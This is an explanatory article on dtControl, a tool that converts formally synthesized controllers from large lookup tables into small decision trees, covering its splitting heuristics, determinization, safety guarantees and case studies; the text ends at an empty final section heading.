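# Jan Křetínský and dtControl: Representing Controllers as Small Decision Trees

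## Synthesized controllers and the problem with lookup tables

dtControl is an open-source program that converts automatically computed controllers into decision trees. A controller, in this field, is a rule that gives, for each state of a system, the actions that may be taken there: whether a car may accelerate at a certain speed and distance from the car in front, say, or which heaters may run at a certain set of room temperatures. Computer scientists also call such a rule a strategy or a policy. Jan Křetínský, a professor at Masaryk University in Brno who is also affiliated with the Technical University of Munich (TU Munich), developed dtControl with a group of colleagues, and they published its two versions in 2020 and 2021. They were responding to a practical nuisance. Software can now compute controllers that come with a mathematical guarantee of good behaviour, but it tends to deliver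 them as tables of tens of thousands to millions of rows, which small devices cannot hold and engineers cannot read.

### From a specification to a controller

Engineers mostly write controllers by hand and then test them, but testing can only expose faults, not rule them out. In controller synthesis, the engineer instead supplies a model, which describes mathematically how the system's state changes under each action, and a specification of the desired behaviour. An algorithm then either constructs a controller that meets the specification in the model or reports failure. *dtControl* (Jackermeier, 2020), a bachelor's thesis that Křetínský supervised, gives the example of a wheeled robot. The model describes how the robot steers, the specification is that it avoid obstacles, and the controller lists the safe velocities and steering angles for every position and orientation. Avoiding obstacles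 is a safety goal (never enter a bad state). The other common kind is reachability (eventually enter a good state).

Such a controller is usually called "correct by construction" because the way the algorithm builds it also proves it correct. The proof applies only to the model, so if an engineer has described the robot wrongly, it doesn't cover the real robot.

A position is a real number, so the robot has infinitely many states and no algorithm can go through them one at a time. SCOTS, a synthesis tool from TU Munich, therefore divides the state space into finitely many cells on a uniform grid. In Rungger and Zamani's path-planning example in *SCOTS*, a vehicle moves in a 10-by-10 area, and the cells are 0.2 wide in each direction and 0.2 radians in orientation, which gives roughly 90,000 cells. For each cell and each action, the tool computes where the centre of the cell ends up after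 one time step, adds a bound on how far from there any other point of the cell could end up, and records every cell that the resulting box touches as a possible successor. The finite model therefore includes every successor that can occur, and possibly some that cannot.

To synthesize a controller for a safety goal, the algorithm starts with all the cells of the finite model that the specification permits and deletes every cell from which no action is certain to lead back into the remaining set. Each deletion can leave other cells without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. For each remaining cell, it then records every action that can only lead to remaining cells. A vehicle that starts in one of these cells and takes only recorded actions therefore never leaves the permitted cells, which is essentially the proof that the controller is safe. While the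 vehicle drives, its computer only has to measure the state, find the cell and pick one of the recorded actions.

This procedure does not favour one safe action over another, and many cells end up with several. A controller that allows several actions in some states is called permissive. Formally, it is a function C: S → 2^A from states to non-empty sets of actions. A second program can choose among the safe actions for fuel economy or comfort, but storing them all takes more space. Determinization drops some of the allowed actions, often leaving one per state, to get a smaller representation. For a safety goal, any selection works as long as every state keeps at least one action, because each recorded action is safe on its own. For reachability goals, the selection needs more care.

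### Two complaints about the output

An algorithm that works cell by cell produces a list, which dtControl takes as input. Uppaal Stratego, a synthesis tool for systems that mix timing, continuous change and chance, writes out a long list of configurations with their actions. The model checkers PRISM and Storm, which compute whether, or with what probability, a model meets a specification, can also export the corresponding controller. According to dtControl's *User Manual*, PRISM's export consists of two files. One assigns actions to numbered states, and the other gives the variable values for each state. SCOTS stores its controllers internally in a compressed form but can also write them as an explicit list. All these formats contain a lookup table with one row for each state or each pair of a state and an allowed action.

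Such tables grow quickly. Ten variables with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, and with ten values each they make ten billion. In *Optimal Symbolic Controllers Determinization for BDD storage*, Zapreev, Verdier and Mazo (2018), working at Delft independently of Křetínský's group, reported sizes of several megabytes even for toy examples. They attributed this to the number of cells, which is exponential in the number of dimensions, and to storing several valid actions per cell. The controllers are meant for embedded devices, which often have a few kilobytes of memory. In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) cite a cruise control for which Uppaal Stratego returned a table of 418 megabytes and 300,000 lines, about a hundred thousand times what a four-kilobyte device could store.

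The other complaint about lookup tables is that nobody can read them. Even a controller that has been proved correct is worth reading, because the proof is only as good as the model, and strange behavior in a controller is often the best sign that the model is wrong. Jackermeier makes this point, and adds that model checkers also produce controllers as counterexamples, which show how a system can fail but are of little use to a programmer who can't follow them. Engineers and certifying authorities have their own reasons to want an explanation. This complaint comes mainly from Křetínský and his co-authors, while the one about memory has outside support from Delft. It hardly needs evidence when a table has 300,000 lines, but whether decision trees solve the problem is much harder to answer.

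### Binary decision diagrams and decision trees

The established way to reduce a controller's size is to store it as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph that represents a function of bits. Each node tests one bit and has one edge for 0 and one for 1, and the construction merges any parts of the graph that compute the same function. To store a controller, a tool writes each state and action as a string of bits and builds a graph that ends in "yes" exactly for the allowed pairs. The savings can be large, but they depend heavily on the order in which the graph tests the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Zapreev and colleagues proved that finding the determinization that yields the smallest BDD is also NP-complete. They noted that controllers for practical applications easily reach hundreds of megabytes even as BDDs. BDDs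 are hard to read as well, because a test on the third bit of a cell's index means almost nothing to an engineer.

A decision tree tests the system's own variables directly. Each decision node holds a predicate, a yes/no test on the state such as "temperature ≤ 20.6", and each leaf holds the action or actions to take. The user starts at the top and follows the answers down to a leaf. A binary tree with n leaves has n − 1 decision nodes and 2n − 1 nodes in total. Sizes here count all nodes unless they are given in decision nodes. A tree must repeat a subtree wherever it is needed, while a BDD can share one copy. Trees make up for this with richer tests and the freedom to use different tests in different branches.

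Decision trees are best known from machine learning, where a program builds a tree from examples and the tree is meant to generalize to new cases. Programmers accept some errors on the examples and try to keep the tree from memorizing them. A tree that represents a controller should instead memorize the lookup table, or a safe part of it, because the table already covers every case that matters and a single wrong leaf could void the proof.

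### How the project developed

Křetínský came to the problem from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. Masaryk University's *CV Jan Kretinsky pro AS* records a doctorate from TU Munich in 2013 and a full professorship in Brno from 2023. The *Homepage of Jan Křetínský* lists affiliations with both universities. The work on trees began between those dates, while he was at IST Austria, a research institute near Vienna.

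In *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee, Křetínský and colleagues (2015) built small trees for Markov decision processes, models in which the controller picks actions and chance decides what follows. The trees kept the most important decisions and were ε-optimal, meaning that their value from the initial state was within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. In *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) turned to games against an adversarial environment, where the tree must reproduce the whole strategy without error. In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) took a cruise-control strategy that Uppaal Stratego had written out as almost 6 million configurations and converted it into a tree of about 2,713 nodes with the same safety guarantee and level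 of performance.

*dtControl* (2020), by Pranav Ashok, Mathias Jackermeier, Pushpak Jagtap, Jan Křetínský, Maximilian Weininger and Majid Zamani, packaged this line of work as a tool. It reads controllers from Uppaal Stratego and from SCOTS, which Zamani wrote with one co-author. It writes each tree both as a drawing and as C code, a chain of if-else statements ready for an embedded device. Version 2.0, written a year later by Ashok, Jackermeier, Křetínský, Weininger, Christoph Weinhuber and Mayank Yadav, added support for PRISM and Storm, a graphical interface, and ways for an expert to suggest tests. *Explaining Controllers via Decision Trees*, the project page of Křetínský's Brno group, LiVe Lab, lists two further papers, one from 2022 on planning with decision-tree controllers and one from 2023 that combines trees with support vector machines, a standard method for classifying data.

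### Ten rooms and two heaters

The 2020 paper opens with the example of a ten-room building in which only two rooms have a heater. The specification requires every room to stay within a certain temperature range. A state is a list of ten temperatures, and an action is a pair of heater settings. SCOTS computed a permissive controller with 52,488 state-action pairs over 26,244 states, an average of two allowed actions per state.

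dtControl's *Developer Manual* includes a few rows of such a table, with temperatures of 18.75, 20.0 or 21.25 degrees and heater settings of 0, 0.5 or 1. When the second and fifth rooms are at 20.0 and all the others are at 18.75, the only permitted action is (1, 1), which turns both heaters fully on. If the second room is at 21.25 instead and the others are unchanged, the table has three rows for that one state: (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). The second heater must still be fully on, but the first can be at any of the three settings.

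Ashok and colleagues applied standard tree learning to the full permissive table and got a tree with 8,648 decision nodes. The tree is this large because it has to reproduce the exact set of allowed actions in every state, and those sets evidently vary with the temperatures of many rooms. They then determinized the table naively, fixing one action per state before building the tree. That left 26,244 rows and gave a tree with 2,703 decision nodes, which is smaller but no more readable. A BDD, the older technique, needs 1,012 nodes for this controller, fewer than either tree. When dtControl chose which actions to drop while building the tree, so that large groups of states could share an action, the tree had 3 decision nodes and 7 nodes in all.

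The tree first tests whether the second room is at or below 20.625 degrees and then, in either branch, whether the fifth room is. Its four leaves are these:

| Second room | Fifth room | First heater | Second heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 20.625 | ≤ 20.625 | on | on |
| ≤ 20.625 | > 20.625 | on | off |
| > 20.625 | ≤ 20.625 | off | on |
| > 20.625 | > 20.625 | off | off |

In the state that the 2020 paper evaluates, the rooms are at 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and so on up to 21.0 degrees. The second room is at 20.2, so the answer to the first test is yes. The fifth is at 20.5, so the answer to the second test is also yes, and both heaters go on. The odd-looking threshold is halfway between the grid values 20.0 and 21.25, on the boundary between two cells. With the second room at 21.25 and the fifth at 20.0, the tree switches the first heater off and the second on, which is one of the three actions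 permitted in the rows above.

Written this way, the controller is a pair of thermostats. The first heater depends only on the temperature of the second room and the second heater only on that of the fifth, which would be hard to notice in a table of 52,488 rows. Ashok and colleagues concluded that the building needs two temperature sensors instead of ten, since the tree doesn't use the temperatures of the other eight rooms. This saves on installation and on the bandwidth for sending readings to the controller. Two bits per time step are enough to identify one of the four leaves.

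The inference is sound for this tree. SCOTS took all ten rooms into account when it worked out which actions were safe, and every action in the tree comes from that table. But the guarantee covers only buildings that start in one of the table's 26,244 states, while the tree returns a heater setting for any temperatures, including those for which SCOTS found no safe action. Zapreev and colleagues had criticized an earlier tree-like method for losing this record of the safe starting states. An owner who installs only two sensors would have to make sure in some other way, perhaps with a handheld thermometer, that the other eight rooms are within the table's range on the day the system is switched on.

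## How dtControl chooses its tests, and whether people can read them

The ten-room tree is readable because it uses three well-chosen tests. Other settings produced thousands of nodes from the same table, so the choice of tests matters a great deal. dtControl builds every tree with one short recursive procedure borrowed from machine learning. The user decides which kinds of test the procedure can use and how it scores them.

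### Splitting until the states agree

dtControl starts with all the states of the lookup table in a single node. If they all have the same set of allowed actions, the node becomes a leaf with that set. Otherwise the program tries candidate predicates, picks the one that leaves the two groups least mixed, and repeats the procedure on each group. Unless the user asks for determinization, it treats each set of actions as a separate label, so {brake, coast} and {brake} count as different even though they share an action.

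To compare candidates, the program needs a number for "mixed", which is the impurity. The usual measure is entropy, from information theory. If a fraction p_B of the states in a group has the action set B, the group's entropy is

H = −Σ p_B log₂ p_B,

where the sum runs over all the action sets in the group. Entropy is 0 when all the states agree and 1 bit when two action sets divide the group evenly.

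For example, a heater controller might have six states, the temperatures 18 to 23, and switch the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off above that. Three states are labelled "on" and three "off", so the entropy is 1 bit. The test "temperature ≤ 20" separates them perfectly and leaves an entropy of 0 on both sides. The test "temperature ≤ 19" puts 18 and 19, both "on", on one side and leaves one "on" and three "off" on the other, which has an entropy of −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾, or about 0.81 bits. The program therefore splits at 20 and needs no further tests.

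The two versions of the tool combine the entropies of the two sides differently. In the 2020 paper, Ashok and colleagues add them, which gives the split at 19 a score of 0.81. In the 2021 paper, Ashok and colleagues weight each side's entropy by its share of the states, which gives 0.54, since four of the six states are on the mixed side. They also tried other measures of impurity. For a cruise control, entropy, which remains the default, led to a tree of 987 nodes, and the Gini index, another standard measure, led to one of 1,065. A cruder measure, which counts only the exceptions in the worse of the two groups, led to a tree of 89,503 nodes.

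In ordinary machine learning, programmers stop this procedure early or prune the finished tree to keep it from fitting its examples too closely. For an exact representation, dtControl does neither, because the tree has to reproduce every row of the table. Jackermeier warns that if the tests cannot distinguish two states, the program would be left with a mixed leaf that it cannot split.

The resulting tree is exact but seldom the smallest possible. Finding the smallest binary decision tree is NP-complete, so dtControl picks the test that looks best at each node and never revises the choice, although a test that looks second best may lead to a much smaller tree. Jackermeier suggests having the program look one step ahead before choosing, which would lengthen the search.

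### Four kinds of test

An axis-aligned predicate compares one variable with a constant, as in "temperature ≤ 20.6". Anybody can read it, and the program can try every one of them, because a variable with k different values in the table allows only k − 1 different cuts. These predicates work poorly when the right action depends on two variables together. Jackermeier's example is a collision-avoidance system that stores how far each of two cars has travelled. The right action depends on the gap, x₁ − x₂, and a tree that can only test x₁ and x₂ separately has to trace a slanted boundary as a staircase, with a test for every step.

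A linear predicate, such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ 10, does the same with one node. There are too many possible weights to try them all, so dtControl uses heuristics. One of them, OC1, starts from a random linear test, adjusts one coefficient at a time, then randomly changes the result and repeats the process. The others use logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, two standard ways of separating two classes of data. For each action set, they look for the flat boundary that best separates its states from all the rest, and dtControl keeps the boundary with the lowest impurity.

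Linear tests shrink some trees much more than others. In Jackermeier's experiments, they reduced the tree for the full permissive ten-room table from 17,297 nodes to 133, but the tree for cruise control only from 987 to 747. Linear tests are also harder to read, because a sum of ten room temperatures, each weighted by its own fitted coefficient, doesn't correspond to anything an engineer would measure.

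Categorical predicates are for variables whose values have no order, such as the state of a communication protocol. If a program numbers the colours red, blue and green as 0, 1 and 2, it can test whether "colour ≤ 1", but no single test of this form separates red and green from blue. Version 2.0 instead gives the node one branch for each value, then merges branches two at a time as long as this raises the impurity by no more than a tolerance the user sets.

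Jackermeier applied this grouping to a protocol that chooses a leader among devices on a FireWire connection. The list of 845 states became a tree of 9 nodes, compared with 18 without grouping. The smaller tree can be read almost at a glance. In many protocol states the controller always picks the action "move", in others its choice depends on the clock, and it picks "round" only at the start. Grouping does not always produce the fewest nodes. For a model of Mars rovers it gave 158, while yes/no tests on single values gave 115. Jackermeier still found the trees with many branches generally easier to interpret, and called the node count "slightly misleading" for this comparison. The user also has to specify in a separate file which variables are categorical.

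The most powerful tests are algebraic predicates, which compare any formula in the state variables, including those with squares, logarithms or sines, to a constant. No program can try every formula, so the user supplies templates, such as d + (v_o − v_f)·c₀ > c₁, where d is the distance between two cars and v_o and v_f are the speeds of our car and the one in front. If the user restricts c₁ to 0, 5 or 10, dtControl tries all three values. If the user leaves c₀ open, dtControl estimates a value by curve fitting.

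This takes an expert's time, and the fitting is fragile. Weinhuber (2020), in *Learning Domain-Specific Predicates in Decision Trees for Explainable Controller Representation*, started from four handwritten formulas for cruise control and replaced more and more of their parts with open coefficients. The tree grew from 13 nodes with no open coefficients to 99 nodes with five. Weinhuber then gave the program only templates of the form "variable ≤ open constant", which amounts to rebuilding axis-aligned tests by curve fitting. The run took 26 minutes instead of 2.5 seconds, and the tree was only 99.99% accurate, so the safety guarantee no longer held.

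### Letting the user decide

Choosing tests by impurity alone would often favor an obscure test over a clear one that is nearly as good, so version 2.0 lets the user give each kind of test a priority between 0 and 1. The program divides each test's impurity by its priority and picks the test with the lowest result. Suppose the best axis-aligned test has an impurity of 0.4 and the best linear test 0.3. With priorities of 1 and ½, the linear test counts as 0.6, so the program picks the axis-aligned one. A test that separates the states perfectly has an impurity of 0, so the program picks it at any priority above 0. It uses tests with priority 0 only where all the others fail to split the states. This lets an expert contribute two or three formulas and leave the rest of the tree to the automatic tests.

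The user can also choose every test by hand. At each node, the interface shows the range and step size of each variable and a list of candidate tests with their impurities. The user can type in a new formula, see its impurity at once, and pick a slightly worse test because it makes more sense. The user can also build a tree automatically and redo only one branch, or start by hand and let the program finish. Weinhuber justifies this mode by saying that explainability is "almost impossible to judge for a machine". A poor choice makes the tree bigger but not unsafe, because the program keeps splitting until the states in every leaf agree.

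### Cruise control, from 418 megabytes to 11 nodes

The example that most shaped version 2.0 is a cruise-control model that Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist published in 2015. A state consists of the speeds of our car and the car in front, and the distance between them. Every second our car accelerates, coasts or brakes, which changes its speed by +2, 0 or −2. The distance must never fall below a safe minimum, and as a secondary aim our car should stay close to the one in front.

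This is the model for which Uppaal Stratego returned the 418-megabyte table. Ashok and colleagues give 1,448 nodes for the corresponding BDD, but their results list that figure among the determinized controllers, and the 2020 paper gives 1,815 for the full controller. The standard algorithm with axis-aligned tests produces the tree of 987 nodes, which nobody could follow. With determinization, the tree has 3 nodes (one test and two leaves). Under this tree, the car brakes until it reaches its minimum speed. It cannot hit the car in front, but it also cannot keep up with it.

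A much better tree follows from school physics. In the worst case, the front car brakes from now until it reaches its minimum speed, which is −6 in this version of the model (the cars can reverse). Suppose both cars are travelling at 10. If our car accelerates for one second and then brakes, both cars are at minimum speed after ten seconds. By then our car has moved forward 38 units and the front car 4, so the gap has shrunk by 34. With a safe distance of 5, our car may accelerate if the gap is at least 39. The same calculation for coasting gives a minimum gap of 21, below which our car has to brake.

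The first test in the tree makes this comparison for accelerating, with the speeds as variables, and the second makes it for coasting. Three more tests cover cars that are already at their minimum or maximum speed. The tree has 11 nodes and keeps every action that the table allows, so a driver or a second program can still choose among them. People worked out the formulas, though, and needed more than one attempt. Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2023) report in *Algebraically explainable controllers* that an earlier handmade tree had 25 nodes and that a bachelor's thesis then reduced it to 11.

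### Deriving the formulas from the table

Jüngermann and colleagues wanted to obtain such formulas without the manual work. They argue that curve fitting is the wrong method because it fits a value at every state, when all that matters is which side of a boundary each state is on. A support vector machine finds such a boundary, but its fast form finds only flat ones. They therefore add the squares and products of the two speeds and the distance to the table, which gives it nine columns. A flat boundary in these nine columns is a quadratic formula in the original three variables.

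The raw formulas are hard to read, with up to 25 terms and coefficients to six decimal places. The program therefore drops variables that make no difference, sets small coefficients to zero where it can, and rounds the others, accepting a change only if every state stays on the correct side. Jüngermann and colleagues also replaced the entropy score with "min-label entropy", which favours tests that separate one action set completely. Ordinary entropy can favour a test that sorts most states well but leaves a few of one kind on both sides, so the tree has to handle them twice. They also gave quadratic tests a low priority, so that simple tests would remove the special cases first.

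For cruise control, this produced an 11-node tree whose two main formulas match the handmade ones except for a constant. The 2023 paper also allows a cleaner comparison of tree sizes than the 2021 paper, because all its trees represent the same 320,523 states. The tree has 869 nodes with axis-aligned tests, 369 with linear tests and 11 with quadratic tests. In the 2021 paper, the 11-node tree tests for a minimum speed of −6, but Jüngermann and colleagues report that the minimum in the table behind the 987-node tree was −10, so the two trees evidently represent slightly different models.

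Cruise control was also the example on which they developed the method, and the results on other examples are more mixed. In 25 of 28 case studies, quadratic tests gave trees at least as small as linear tests did, but in only 8 were the trees less than half the size. The tree for the permissive ten-room controller has 49 nodes, the fewest possible for a binary tree, because each of the 25 different sets of allowed actions needs its own leaf. Yet some of its tests have up to 35 terms, and Jüngermann and colleagues concede that the tree is "not particularly explainable". By the same reasoning, a permissive tree needs at least 475 nodes for their helicopter model and 1,839 for a truck with a trailer. Better tests cannot make those controllers readable unless the tree also drops some of the allowed actions.

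### What the tree revealed about the model

Ashok and colleagues report in both 2020 and 2021 that a small cruise-control tree exposed a fault in the model, but their two accounts differ. In the 2020 paper, they say they noticed from a tree with "very few nodes" that the car slows down when the car in front is far away. The only tree in that paper's results for this model that fits the description has 3 nodes. In the 2021 paper, they credit the 11-node tree, do not describe the fault, and attribute the 3-node tree's constant braking to determinization.

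Jüngermann and colleagues attribute the problem to how the model handles cars beyond the sensor's range of 200 units. Once the front car is out of range, the model allows a new car to appear at a distance of 200 with any speed, including −10, which means it is reversing towards ours. If our car is at full speed, 200 units are not enough to avoid a crash. The controller therefore has to slow down as the gap approaches 200, although both cars may drive at full speed at a gap of 150. They repaired the model by extending the sensor's range and limiting how fast a car can reverse.

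This explanation fits the 2021 account better. Determinization can turn a correct model into a tree that always brakes, even on an empty road, so such a tree doesn't reveal a fault in the model. A tree that keeps all the allowed actions does, because it shows that braking is compulsory where it should be optional. Whichever tree it was, this is the best evidence in the dtControl papers that people can read the trees, although the person who read this one was one of the tool's own developers. The safety proof was valid for the model, and someone had to look at the controller to see that the model was wrong.

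### Do the trees make sense to anyone else?

The other evidence is more examples. The dtControl website fairly describes the ten-room tree as "small and explainable", and the FireWire tree is also a good example. Ashok and colleagues mention in 2021 that dtControl had helped with understanding and checking a controller in manufacturing, but their source is a private communication from Jonis Kiesbye. In 2022 Kiesbye was the first author of *Planning via model checking with decision-tree controllers*, a paper at the robotics conference ICRA that LiVe Lab lists among the project's publications. The paper suggests that someone outside the original team found the trees worth using, although Ashok and Křetínský are two of its four authors, and people can use a controller without understanding it.

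The developers have been fairly critical of their own work. In 2020 they called the ten-room tree "immediately explainable", but a year later they wrote that the first version of the tool "uses predicates without natural interpretation". That criticism applies much more to fitted linear tests than to a pair of temperature thresholds, and it also helped to introduce the new version, but it shows that they did not assume a small tree was automatically clear. In 2023 Jüngermann and colleagues still named explainability as a key aspect to improve. They wrote that the program would ideally justify the coefficients in each complex test.

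None of the three papers reports a test with human readers. Their evidence for explainability consists of node counts and individual cases. Node counts are enough at the extremes, since anyone can follow 3 nodes and nobody can follow 987, but they are a much weaker guide to whether people can read a tree of 49 nodes with 35 terms in a test. A simple experiment would give engineers a controller as a tree, a BDD or a table, ask them which actions it allows in a given state or what is wrong with the model, and compare their answers.

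## Dropping allowed actions: memory saved and guarantees kept

Determinization lets states with different sets of allowed actions share a leaf, as long as they have one action in common. The size of the tree then depends on which actions the program drops. For the 2020 paper, Ashok and colleagues tried picking one allowed action per state at random. The cruise-control tree grew from 987 nodes to 382,737, more than the 295,615 states in the table. Neighbouring states that had shared a set of actions now had different single actions, so the tree had to separate them.

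### Before, after or during construction

The simplest approach is to choose the actions before building the tree. Engineers often have a rule for this, such as taking the action with the smallest norm (roughly, the one that uses the least energy). That rule cut the number of leaves for cruise control from 494 to 282, but it isn't based on which states the tree could usefully group together.

Safe pruning, which Ashok and colleagues introduced in 2019, works on the finished tree instead. If two leaves under the same decision node share an action, the program deletes both and turns the node into a leaf with the shared actions. For example, if one leaf allows only braking and the other allows braking or coasting, the merged leaf allows only braking. The program can repeat this for several rounds.

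They measured how pruning affects tree size and performance on a cruise-control model. They pruned the tree of safe actions, used Uppaal Stratego to look for the best controller among the actions that remained, and built an exact tree of the result. Without pruning, the tree had 2,713 nodes and the controller's accumulated distance to the front car was 2,627, where lower is better. One round of pruning gave 1,725 nodes and a distance of 3,618, and two rounds gave 1,267 nodes and 4,240. When the program also stopped splitting any group of fewer than 20 states, the tree shrank only a little further, to 1,131 nodes, but the distance rose to 14,039.

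Pruning also has the drawback that the program must first build the large tree. Because merging starts at the leaves, it seldom reaches the tests near the root.

dtControl therefore offers a third way, which is to drop actions while it builds the tree. In safe early stopping, the program stops splitting a node as soon as all its states have at least one allowed action in common, and makes a leaf with that action. A user who wants to keep more freedom can have the leaf hold all the common actions.

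To find tests that quickly lead to such leaves, the 2020 version of the program uses a heuristic called MaxFreq ("maximal frequencies"). At each node, it counts how many states allow each action and provisionally gives every state the most frequent of its allowed actions. It chooses a test by the entropy of these provisional labels, then repeats the count in each of the two new nodes. This method gave the ten-room tree its 4 leaves and the cruise-control tree its 2, though the car controlled by the latter always brakes.

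### One test instead of two

MaxFreq settles on the provisional labels before it compares the tests, and this can mislead it. In the 2021 paper, Ashok and colleagues show the problem on a grid of six states, each with a position x and y and a set of allowed actions:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | a, c | b, c |
| y = 2 | a, c | b, c |
| y = 1 | a | b |

Four states allow c, while three allow a and three allow b. MaxFreq therefore labels the upper four states c, and the lower two keep one a and one b. The test "y < 1.5" separates the c's from the a and the b. Its entropy, weighted by the number of states on each side, is 0.33 bits. The test "x < 1.5" puts two c's on each side, with the a on one side and the b on the other, for an entropy of 0.92 bits. MaxFreq chooses the test on y and then needs another test to separate a from b.

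But every state on the left allows a and every state on the right allows b, so the single test "x < 1.5" is enough. MaxFreq misses this test because it has already labelled four of the states c.

Version 2.0 uses multi-label entropy, which Jackermeier developed in the thesis. It looks at each group of states after the split and works with the full sets of actions. If the states in the group have an action in common, the group's impurity is 0. Otherwise it is

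−Σ f_a log₂ f_a,

where the sum runs over the actions and f_a is the fraction of states in the group that allow action a. On the grid, the test on x scores 0 because both sides have a common action. The test on y scores 0.33, as before, because the lower two states have none. The program picks the test on x and is finished.

The fractions can add up to more than 1 because a state may allow several actions, so this is not entropy in the strict sense but an estimate that is quick to compute. Ideally, the program would try every possible determinization for every test. Ashok and colleagues proved that it would only have to consider those that leave one action per state, but even these are too many to try. With two choices in each of 26,244 states, their number has almost 8,000 digits.

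### Why safety carries over

An exact tree returns the same actions as the table for every state in the table. It is the same controller in a different format, so anything that holds for the table's controller, including how well it performs, also holds for the tree's.

A determinized tree is a different controller from the table, but in each state it allows at least one action, and only actions that the table allows. The system can therefore do nothing under the tree that it couldn't do under the table. So if the table always keeps the system out of bad states, the tree does too, and the proof doesn't have to be repeated.

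This argument depends on every state in a leaf allowing the leaf's action. Ordinary machine learning would choose the action by majority vote. Ashok and colleagues gave an example in 2019 of a leaf with ten states, eight of which allow a certain action. A majority vote would permit the action in all ten, including the two where it may cause a crash.

The argument can fail for reachability. Suppose a robot is one step from its goal and the table allows it to wait or to move forward. If it chooses at random each time, the chance that it is still waiting after ten steps is less than one in a thousand, and it will reach the goal with probability 1. If determinization keeps only "wait", the robot never reaches the goal, because the table's guarantee depended on it eventually moving forward. MaxFreq could easily cause this failure, since many states tend to allow waiting.

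Ashok and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2021 and proposed solving it during synthesis. The tool that computes the controller should record only actions that make progress towards the target. If every recorded action reduces the largest number of steps the robot might still need, the robot reaches the target whichever of these actions are kept. A dtControl user has to know whether the synthesis tool does this, because the table lists states and actions but not where the actions lead.

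### What the guarantee rests on

A tree is at most as safe as the table it was built from. SCOTS includes every successor that could occur and errs on the side of forbidding too much. Other synthesis tools are less strict, such as the one presented in *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), which handles systems so complicated that no algorithm can compute their successors exactly. It takes a regular grid of sample points in each cell, simulates each action from each point, and records the cells in which the simulations end. With four points per dimension and two dimensions, it runs 16 simulations per cell and action.

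If a dangerous outcome falls between the samples, the tool records an unsafe action as safe. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss corner cases, and suggest taking more samples and checking the result statistically. They also compress their controllers into decision trees, using an algorithm that merges neighbouring cells into larger boxes where the allowed actions are the same. The compression is exact, so it also preserves any mistakes from the sampling.

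dtControl also needs a finite table in which the allowed actions depend only on the current state, and it does not handle controllers that assign probabilities to their actions. Some tasks require memory. For example, a delivery robot that has to visit a depot before a customer may need to turn left or right at the same spot, depending on whether it has been to the depot. The user can add that fact to the state as another column in the table. Any finite memory can be added this way, although the table may grow by a factor equal to the number of memory values.

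Linear tests can break the guarantee when the state is continuous. The table has one row per grid cell, and the tree is exact for those rows. An axis-aligned threshold normally lies on the boundary between cells, so a real measurement falls on the same side as its cell. A slanted boundary can cut through a cell, so a measurement in that cell may get an action meant for a neighbouring one. To keep the guarantee, the device should first round the measurement to the grid.

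### How small the trees get

The 2020 paper reports most of its results in decision paths, one for each leaf. Ashok and colleagues chose this unit because they had in mind a sensor, separate from the controller, that works out which leaf the current state belongs to and sends only that leaf's number. For cartpole, the standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the original controller has 271 states, so sending the state takes 9 bits per time step. The determinized tree has 6 paths, so sending the leaf number takes 3 bits. The theoretical minimum for this system is 1 bit.

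The ten case studies include eight permissive controllers, and for five of these the best tree has fewer than ten decision nodes. The other two controllers allow only one action per state, so no actions can be dropped. One of them, for an aircraft, has 2,135,056 states, and its exact tree still has 456,929 paths, an average of fewer than five states per path. Linear tests reduce the number of paths only to 407,523.

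For the 2021 paper, Ashok and colleagues compared determinized trees with determinized BDDs on seven permissive controllers. All the sizes in this table are total nodes:

| Controller | States | BDD | Tree, version 1 | Tree, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 271 | 127 | 11 | 7 |
| Ten rooms | 26,244 | 128 | 7 | 7 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 870 | 221 | 123 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 1,448 | 3 | 3 |
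| Voltage converter (dcdc) | 593,089 | 381 | 9 | 5 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 18,186 | 42,561 | 31,499 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | none within 3 hours | 127 | 97 |

Multi-label entropy made every tree smaller except the two that were already as small as possible. The trees are also much smaller than the BDDs, with the clear exception of the truck with a trailer. That exception is worse for trees than the table shows, because in 2020 the same group reported a BDD of 10,574 nodes for this controller with all its allowed actions intact. But the 2020 results also include a tree with linear tests and 12,611 paths, or 25,221 nodes, which is smaller than either tree in the 2021 table. The 2021 paper does not explain the difference.

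The comparison somewhat favours trees. Ashok and colleagues kept the smallest of 20 attempts at each BDD, which is generous to BDDs, but they fixed the actions before building it, either by smallest norm or by frequency. The trees benefited from determinization during construction. The two formats also store slightly different information. A BDD returns "no" for every state outside the table, while a tree is built without those states and returns some action for them anyway. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues converted a controller for two water tanks that could always take the same action. The tree was a single leaf, while the smallest BDD had 65 nodes, mainly because it also had to handle inputs that never occur.

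However, building a BDD took about ten times as long as building a tree in the 2019 experiments, and the developers warn on the dtControl website that building a BDD for one of the larger controllers can take more than 11 gigabytes of memory.

### From nodes to bytes

None of these figures measures memory. A row of a lookup table holds a value for every variable as well as the action. A tree node with an axis-aligned test needs the number of a variable, a constant and the locations of the next nodes. A linear test over ten room temperatures needs up to ten coefficients and a constant. A BDD node needs no constant. The 2020 and 2021 papers do not give the size of any tree in bytes, as a file or as a compiled program.

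If a node takes 8 bytes, a device with four kilobytes of memory has room for about 500 nodes. The helicopter tree would fit, at about one kilobyte, but the tree for the truck with a trailer would need about 250 kilobytes. For most of the controllers in the table above, the trees are so small that the exact size of a node hardly matters.

dtControl writes a C file for every tree it builds, and the file contains nothing but nested if-else statements. The ten-room file has three of them, one for each test. The code needs no libraries, loops or search through a table. Its running time depends on the number of tests on the path, which here is always two. This number appears in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a survey of how to measure a controller's complexity, under the name "decision speed", as a promising measure that researchers have rarely explored.

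### Sharing repeated branches

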